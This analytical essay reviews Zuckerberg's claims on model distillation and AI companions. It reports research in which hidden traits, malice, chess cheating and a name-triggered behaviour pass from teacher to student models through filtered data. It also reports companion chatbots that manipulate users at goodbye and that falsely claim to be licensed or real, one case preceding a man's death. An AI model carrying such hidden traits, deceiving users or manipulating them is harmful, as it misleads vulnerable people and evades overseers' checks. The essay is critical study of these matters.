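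*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the effect also occurred with code and written-out reasoning. In the code experiment, a teacher with a favourite animal wrote short programs, and the researchers removed any that hinted at the animal. In the reasoning experiment, a teacher that earlier training had made malicious worked through school maths problems. The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers and no visible malice, but the student still picked up some of the malice. This procedure is very close to the first two steps of Zuckerberg's method.

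The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeats the finding that numbers from GPT-4.1 didn't pass the love of owls to Qwen, Alibaba's model. A theorem in the original study helps explain why, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds on it.

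Suppose a teacher model and a student model start with identical weights, and training shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any inputs, their outputs now differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. This guarantee doesn't hold if the two models started with different weights, because training on the same outputs then affects different parts of the network. The theorem covers only one small step and doesn't predict how visible the trait will become.

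Researchers disagreed about how robust the effect was. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tied it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and little when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the training speed separately for each setting. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student named cats 3% of the time if all its weights were trained and 87% of the time if only the smallest add-on was. But full training also transferred the trait when they used far more data, so a large company can't assume that training all the weights protects it.

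A shared base isn't strictly necessary either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small open models and compared each student with controls that had learned from a neutral teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students beat every control, and the typical gain in the chance of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% did, and the typical gain was 0.8 points, although one student gained 61. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), however, reports no transfer between Qwen and another model, OLMo.

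When a teacher and student share a base model, the student can pick up behaviors as well as tastes. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at chess raised its student's rate of attempted cheating from 10.9% to 58.3%. In both, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can get those probabilities, so distilling from open models may carry a greater risk of passing on such behaviors.

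*A balloon effect* (2026) found that stricter filtering, which banned some tokens from the data, weakened the transfer but did not end it. Egan and colleagues instead trained copies of one student model on several unrelated datasets from the same teacher and looked for the change in weights that all the copies shared. Exaggerating that change made the model bring up the hidden trait in conversation, and removing the change suppressed the trait with almost no loss of performance. They tested this only on preferences for animals.

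The most direct test of Zuckerberg's case came from CTGT, an American AI company. It distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into a new model meant for financial calculations, then compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, one of each pair about China. DeepSeek's model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and the new model said there was, Albergotti reported. The censorship hadn't carried over, though CTGT tried only one pair of models. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. That seems to conflict with CTGT's result, but those developers started from the Chinese weights, whereas a distilled model can start from another developer's weights.

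Zuckerberg's conclusion is therefore sounder than his reasoning. Distilling maths and code from DeepSeek into Llama will probably transfer little else, but mainly because the two have different base models. If the student shares the teacher's base, other traits can transfer even when the answers are correct and the data looks clean. His last step, expert testing, would then have to catch what the filters missed, and testers can easily overlook a trait they have no reason to look for.

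### The dispute over distillation

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by extracting billions of tokens from them, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies said the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide their identities and get around regional bans. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of this data.

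If that is right, American models' outputs help explain how DeepSeek did so much with so few chips. But the advisory doesn't quantify their contribution, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about China's AI sector as a whole. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period. R1 had first appeared in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

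Zuckerberg had taken the other side a month earlier in the Meta essay. He wrote that some people had "tried to frame distillation as harmful", and defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He argued that all AI models derive from human knowledge, and that the United States would not lead in open models if it ruled out distillation.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique and object to false identities and broken terms of use, which Zuckerberg's principle doesn't cover. The harder question is whether a company may forbid customers to train on answers they have paid for. His principle implies that it may not, which is hard to reconcile with a Muse licence whose terms extend to the model's outputs. The principle also works against the export controls he wants to keep, because a lab that can't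 buy the best chips can still distil models that others trained on them.

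## Could AI companions make up for missing friends?

Patel said people already had meaningful relationships with AI friends and therapists, and asked how to make sure these were healthy. Zuckerberg answered that he designs products on the principle that people are smart and know what is valuable in their lives. If he thinks something they do is bad and they think it is valuable, he said, "most of the time in my experience, they're right and you're wrong". He preferred to see how people behaved before ruling anything out.

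He then cited a statistic he found "crazy", that the average American has fewer than three friends but would like "something like 15". He took this to mean that people feel more alone than they want to. He thought AI would "probably not" replace in-person contact, which he considered better in many ways for those who can get it. He said AI companions carried "a little bit of stigma", but he expected society to find words for why their users were acting rationally. He also expected companions to become more lifelike, until people could have an always-on video chat with one. He said people already commonly ask Meta AI how to have a hard conversation with a girlfriend or a boss.

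Some headlines went further than Zuckerberg had. The Irish Times ran a column headed *Zuckerberg saying AI will cure loneliness is like big tobacco suggesting cigarettes* (2025), and the headline of Slashdot's *Zuckerberg's Grand Vision* added "Most of Your Friends Will Be AI". He told Patel neither of these things. But he brought up people's missing friends when Patel asked about AI relationships, so it was fair to conclude that he saw AI as part of the answer. Pixel Envy's *Meta's A.I. Television* quotes Paul Fairie, who compared this to offering twelve photographs of eggs to someone who is short of twelve eggs.

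### Three friends, or fifteen?

Zuckerberg's figure for how many friends people have is somewhat low. Pew Research Center's *What does friendship look like in America?* reports that of 5,057 adults surveyed in July 2023, 53% had one to four close friends, 38% had five or more and 8% had none. Pixel Envy adds that 39% had one to three, which makes the median four. YouGov asked 39,951 adults in May 2023 and found that 55% had between two and five.

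Zuckerberg's "three friends" figure probably came from the Survey Center on American Life's *May 2021 American Perspectives Survey* (2021), according to Pixel Envy. The survey covered 2,019 adults. The Independent reported that 49% of them had three or fewer close friends, so about half had at least four. A later survey, *Social Connection in America* (2025), found that 39% of people had two or fewer close relationships.

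All these surveys asked about close friends or relationships, while Zuckerberg spoke of people someone "would consider friends". His number is further off with that looser wording. *The American Friendship Project* (Pennington, Hall and colleagues, 2024) let people decide who counted as a friend, and some included partners and siblings. In 2023, about half of the 2,243 adults surveyed said they had six or more friends.

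Zuckerberg had better grounds for thinking friendship was declining. The share of adults with ten or more close friends fell from 33% in 1990 to 13% in 2021, according to Axios' *America's "Friendscape" crisis* (2021). Pennington and colleagues caution that changes in how researchers ask the question can produce some of these declines.

The 15 probably comes from Robin Dunbar, a British psychologist who describes social life as a set of nested circles. One circle holds about five people who would drop everything to help in a crisis. The circle of 15 adds the people someone regularly spends time with and would trust with their children. Larger circles hold about 50 and 150 people. Phone records show similar clusters, though the second averages about 11 people rather than 15. *Dunbar's friendship circles*, by Belshaw, quotes a passage from The Atlantic in which Dunbar explains that the circles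 exist mainly because time is limited and close relationships take a lot of it.

Dunbar's number therefore describes how many people someone can keep up with, not how many more they want. Zuckerberg seems to have subtracted a count of close friends from the size of a wider circle. His explanation for 15, that beyond it people feel "too busy", is also about time, which an AI companion uses up too.

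YouGov's *Friendship and Loneliness* (2026) measured the demand for friends directly by asking 1,066 adults in June 2026 how many close friends they had and how many they would ideally have. About 47% had two or fewer, which is closer to Zuckerberg's "fewer than three" than the other surveys' results. The medians work out at three actual friends and four ideal ones. Only 15% wanted ten or more. For the average to reach 15 friends, the 11% who wanted more than ten would have to want about 100 each.

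The gap at the median is only one friend, but some people are much worse off. In the same poll, 17% had no close friends and only 5% wanted none, so at least about 12% had none and wanted some. That figure supports Zuckerberg's argument better than his own statistic does, because it isolates people with a real shortage of friends.

Most other people seem to want more from the friends they already have. Pennington and colleagues found that 76% of adults with at least one friend were satisfied with how many they had. Only 57 or 58% were satisfied with the time they spent with their friends, and between 40 and 47% wanted to be closer to them. A chatbot could help by getting someone through a hard conversation with a friend, but it could make things worse if it takes up time they might have spent with friends.

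### What the experiments found

The best evidence for Zuckerberg's side comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, typing to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale after either kind of chat. It fell by 3 points after YouTube, which could have been chance, and rose by 5 among people who did nothing. The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human one, and matching a 15-minute chat with a stranger doesn't show that a chatbot can make up for a missing friend.

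In a larger, week-long experiment, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes each day and rated their loneliness before and after, while 362 others just gave a daily rating. The daily chat lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average, but the benefit doesn't seem to have built up over the week. The study's regression coefficients imply that the ratings people gave before each chat fell by about 1.35 points a day. In the group without a chatbot, ratings fell by 1.42 points a day. People in both groups may have grown less lonely because they liked being asked.

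In another experiment, with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues gave GPT-4 three different sets of instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points when it acted as a caring companion and 2.1 points when it acted as a businesslike assistant, but didn't fall when it did only sums, grammar and unit conversion. The researchers' analysis suggested that the difference depended mainly on whether people felt heard.

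*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people. The researchers assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in an expressive one, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could explain both changes.

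People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for how they started. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, and most had never used a companion app. The trial is therefore weak evidence about people who spend hours with an AI girlfriend.

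Longer studies give Zuckerberg less support:

- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of chatting with Replika, a companion app, with 21 days of word games. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reports that the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or in their relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.
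- In a six-week trial by Cachia and colleagues (2026), college students with a wellness companion became less lonely than students without one, and felt more connected to their university. De Freitas, who reviews the trial, is also one of its authors. The control group got nothing, so another kind of attention might have worked as well.
- Li and colleagues (2026) found that texting a randomly chosen fellow human every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them.
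- *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, another companion app, for about a year. Sustained companionship went with lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with others. Only 439 of the 1,182 users came back for the second survey. A bad year could also make someone see fewer people, feel worse and rely more on a chatbot.

De Freitas calls the relief from companions "acute rather than durable", which fits the week-long experiment well. Cachia's trial suggests that a companion designed for the purpose can do somewhat better. It is still unclear whether companions displace human contact. The Character.AI study gives reason to doubt Zuckerberg's "probably not", but a randomised trial of heavy use over many months would be a much better test.

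### Do people choose what is good for them?

Patel said he was "pretty libertarian" about such things, but he doubted that people on TikTok would say they were happy with the time they spent there. He described a demonstration by Meta's team in which he sat at a breakfast table while Reels, Meta's short videos, scrolled past at the edge of his vision. He suggested that an AI girlfriend might be there next. He worried that people were removing all the friction that keeps technology from "reward-hacking" them, or triggering the feeling of reward without the good that usually comes with it.

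Zuckerberg replied that the demonstration was only meant to show multitasking and holograms, and that people wouldn't like things constantly competing for their attention. He said good glasses should "get out of the way". That is sensible about glasses, but it doesn't address the point about TikTok, because many people keep using an app even though they dislike how long they spend on it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same objection more generally. He wrote that Zuckerberg's "optimization targets are subtly wrong", and that Zuckerberg assumed any choice a company persuades people to make must be good for them, however much the company has distorted their options. Revealed preference works well for a choice between two brands of soap, but badly when the product also influences how much people want to keep using it.

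An audit that De Freitas summarises found that five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye. One companion said it existed "solely for you", and another pretended to grab the user's wrist. In experiments, these tactics kept people talking for longer. A company that treated the extra time as evidence of what users prefer would wrongly conclude that they liked being made to feel guilty.

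Mowshowitz conceded that good AI friends and therapists were possible and that Meta could build them, though he didn't expect it to. He was more hopeful in a later post, *AI Companion Piece*, where he thought a companion could encourage its user to go outside and make friends, and that a company with a good reputation might sell it successfully. Byrne Hobart, a finance writer, replied that people would leave such a companion for "the one who loves them just the way they are". Mowshowitz agreed that some would.

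Other critics object to the idea of friendship behind the product. In *Mark Zuckerberg's dream for AI chatbots to become your friend* (Lake, 2025), Justin McLeod, then head of the dating app Hinge, called it "extraordinarily reductive" to think of a friend as someone who says all the right things at the right moment. He compared AI companionship to junk food, which feels good at the time but leaves people less healthy, and thought it would displace human relationships. Hinge makes money from people meeting each other, but that doesn't make him wrong. Meta responded by pointing to Zuckerberg's remarks about hard conversations and in-person contact.

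Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, had argued since long before ChatGPT that machines offer company without the demands of friendship. People learn patience and compromise partly because their friends have needs of their own, so someone used to a companion that asks for nothing may find real people harder to bear. Some companion apps now produce pleas for attention, but users who respond are looking after something that, as far as anyone knows, has no needs.

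The best reply is that many lonely people have no friend available instead. Someone who is housebound, recently widowed or awake at three in the morning may have only a chatbot to talk to, and in the 15-minute experiment, having nobody was the worst option. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said without being asked that it had stopped them thinking about suicide. That isn't proof, but it would be reckless to dismiss it. Li found that a human stranger works better, but somebody has to find that stranger and persuade them to text every day.

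This reply supports offering companions to isolated people and judging the companions by whether those people are better off months later. It gives much less support to promoting them to everyone who has three friends. It also depends on the company behind the companion being trustworthy.

### Meta's own chatbots

Zuckerberg spoke of "a handful of companies" making virtual therapists and girlfriends as if Meta weren't one of them. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* pointed out that AI Studio, where Meta lets users create chatbot characters, was full of therapist bots. The outlet had found that some claimed to be licensed and made up credentials. Meta didn't answer its specific questions and said it was "continuously learning and improving our products". In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had misled people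 by presenting chatbots as mental health tools. Meta said it labelled its AIs clearly and told users they weren't licensed professionals, which is a weak defence when the bots themselves claim to be licensed.

Three days before the interview came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual talk with users who said they were minors. According to 404 Media, Meta accused the reporters of forcing "fringe" scenarios. Reporters who set out to break a chatbot can show that its safeguards fail, but not how often real children have such conversations.

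Reuters found stronger evidence in August 2025, when it published parts of Meta's internal rules for chatbots. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but called the passages erroneous and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. So at least one serious charge rests on Meta's own document rather than a hostile test or an anonymous source, although the document doesn't show how many children had such conversations.

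Reuters also reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mind had declined after a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" assured him she was real and gave him an address in New York. He believed the chatbot and set out to meet her, but he fell on the way and later died of his injuries. He was the kind of vulnerable user that AI companions are supposed to help.

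Zuckerberg's role in Meta's rules on AI companions for minors is disputed. In January 2026, Reuters reported on documents that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit over child safety on Meta's platforms. The state alleged that he had rejected his safety staff's advice to limit these companions more tightly. Meta said the state was choosing documents selectively and that the documents showed he had wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

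In December 2025, Meta also began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see, except in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. It had announced the change in October. People who used Meta AI couldn't opt out. Meta said it wouldn't target ads using conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. That list doesn't clearly cover a quarrel with a girlfriend, which was Zuckerberg's own example. The policy gives Meta a reason to want people to confide more in its companions, though it doesn't prove that Meta designs them to encourage this.

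In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and several other companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from them. Such an order doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion services to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to remind children to take breaks. Another California law bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional, which 404 Media had caught Meta's bots doing.

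Meta's product changes were mainly for teenagers. After the Reuters report, it said it was training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, and in October 2025 it announced parental controls. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready, though they could still use the Meta AI assistant. Zuckerberg had warned Patel against being "too prescriptive upfront", and Meta added these restrictions for teenagers after seeing how its chatbots behaved.
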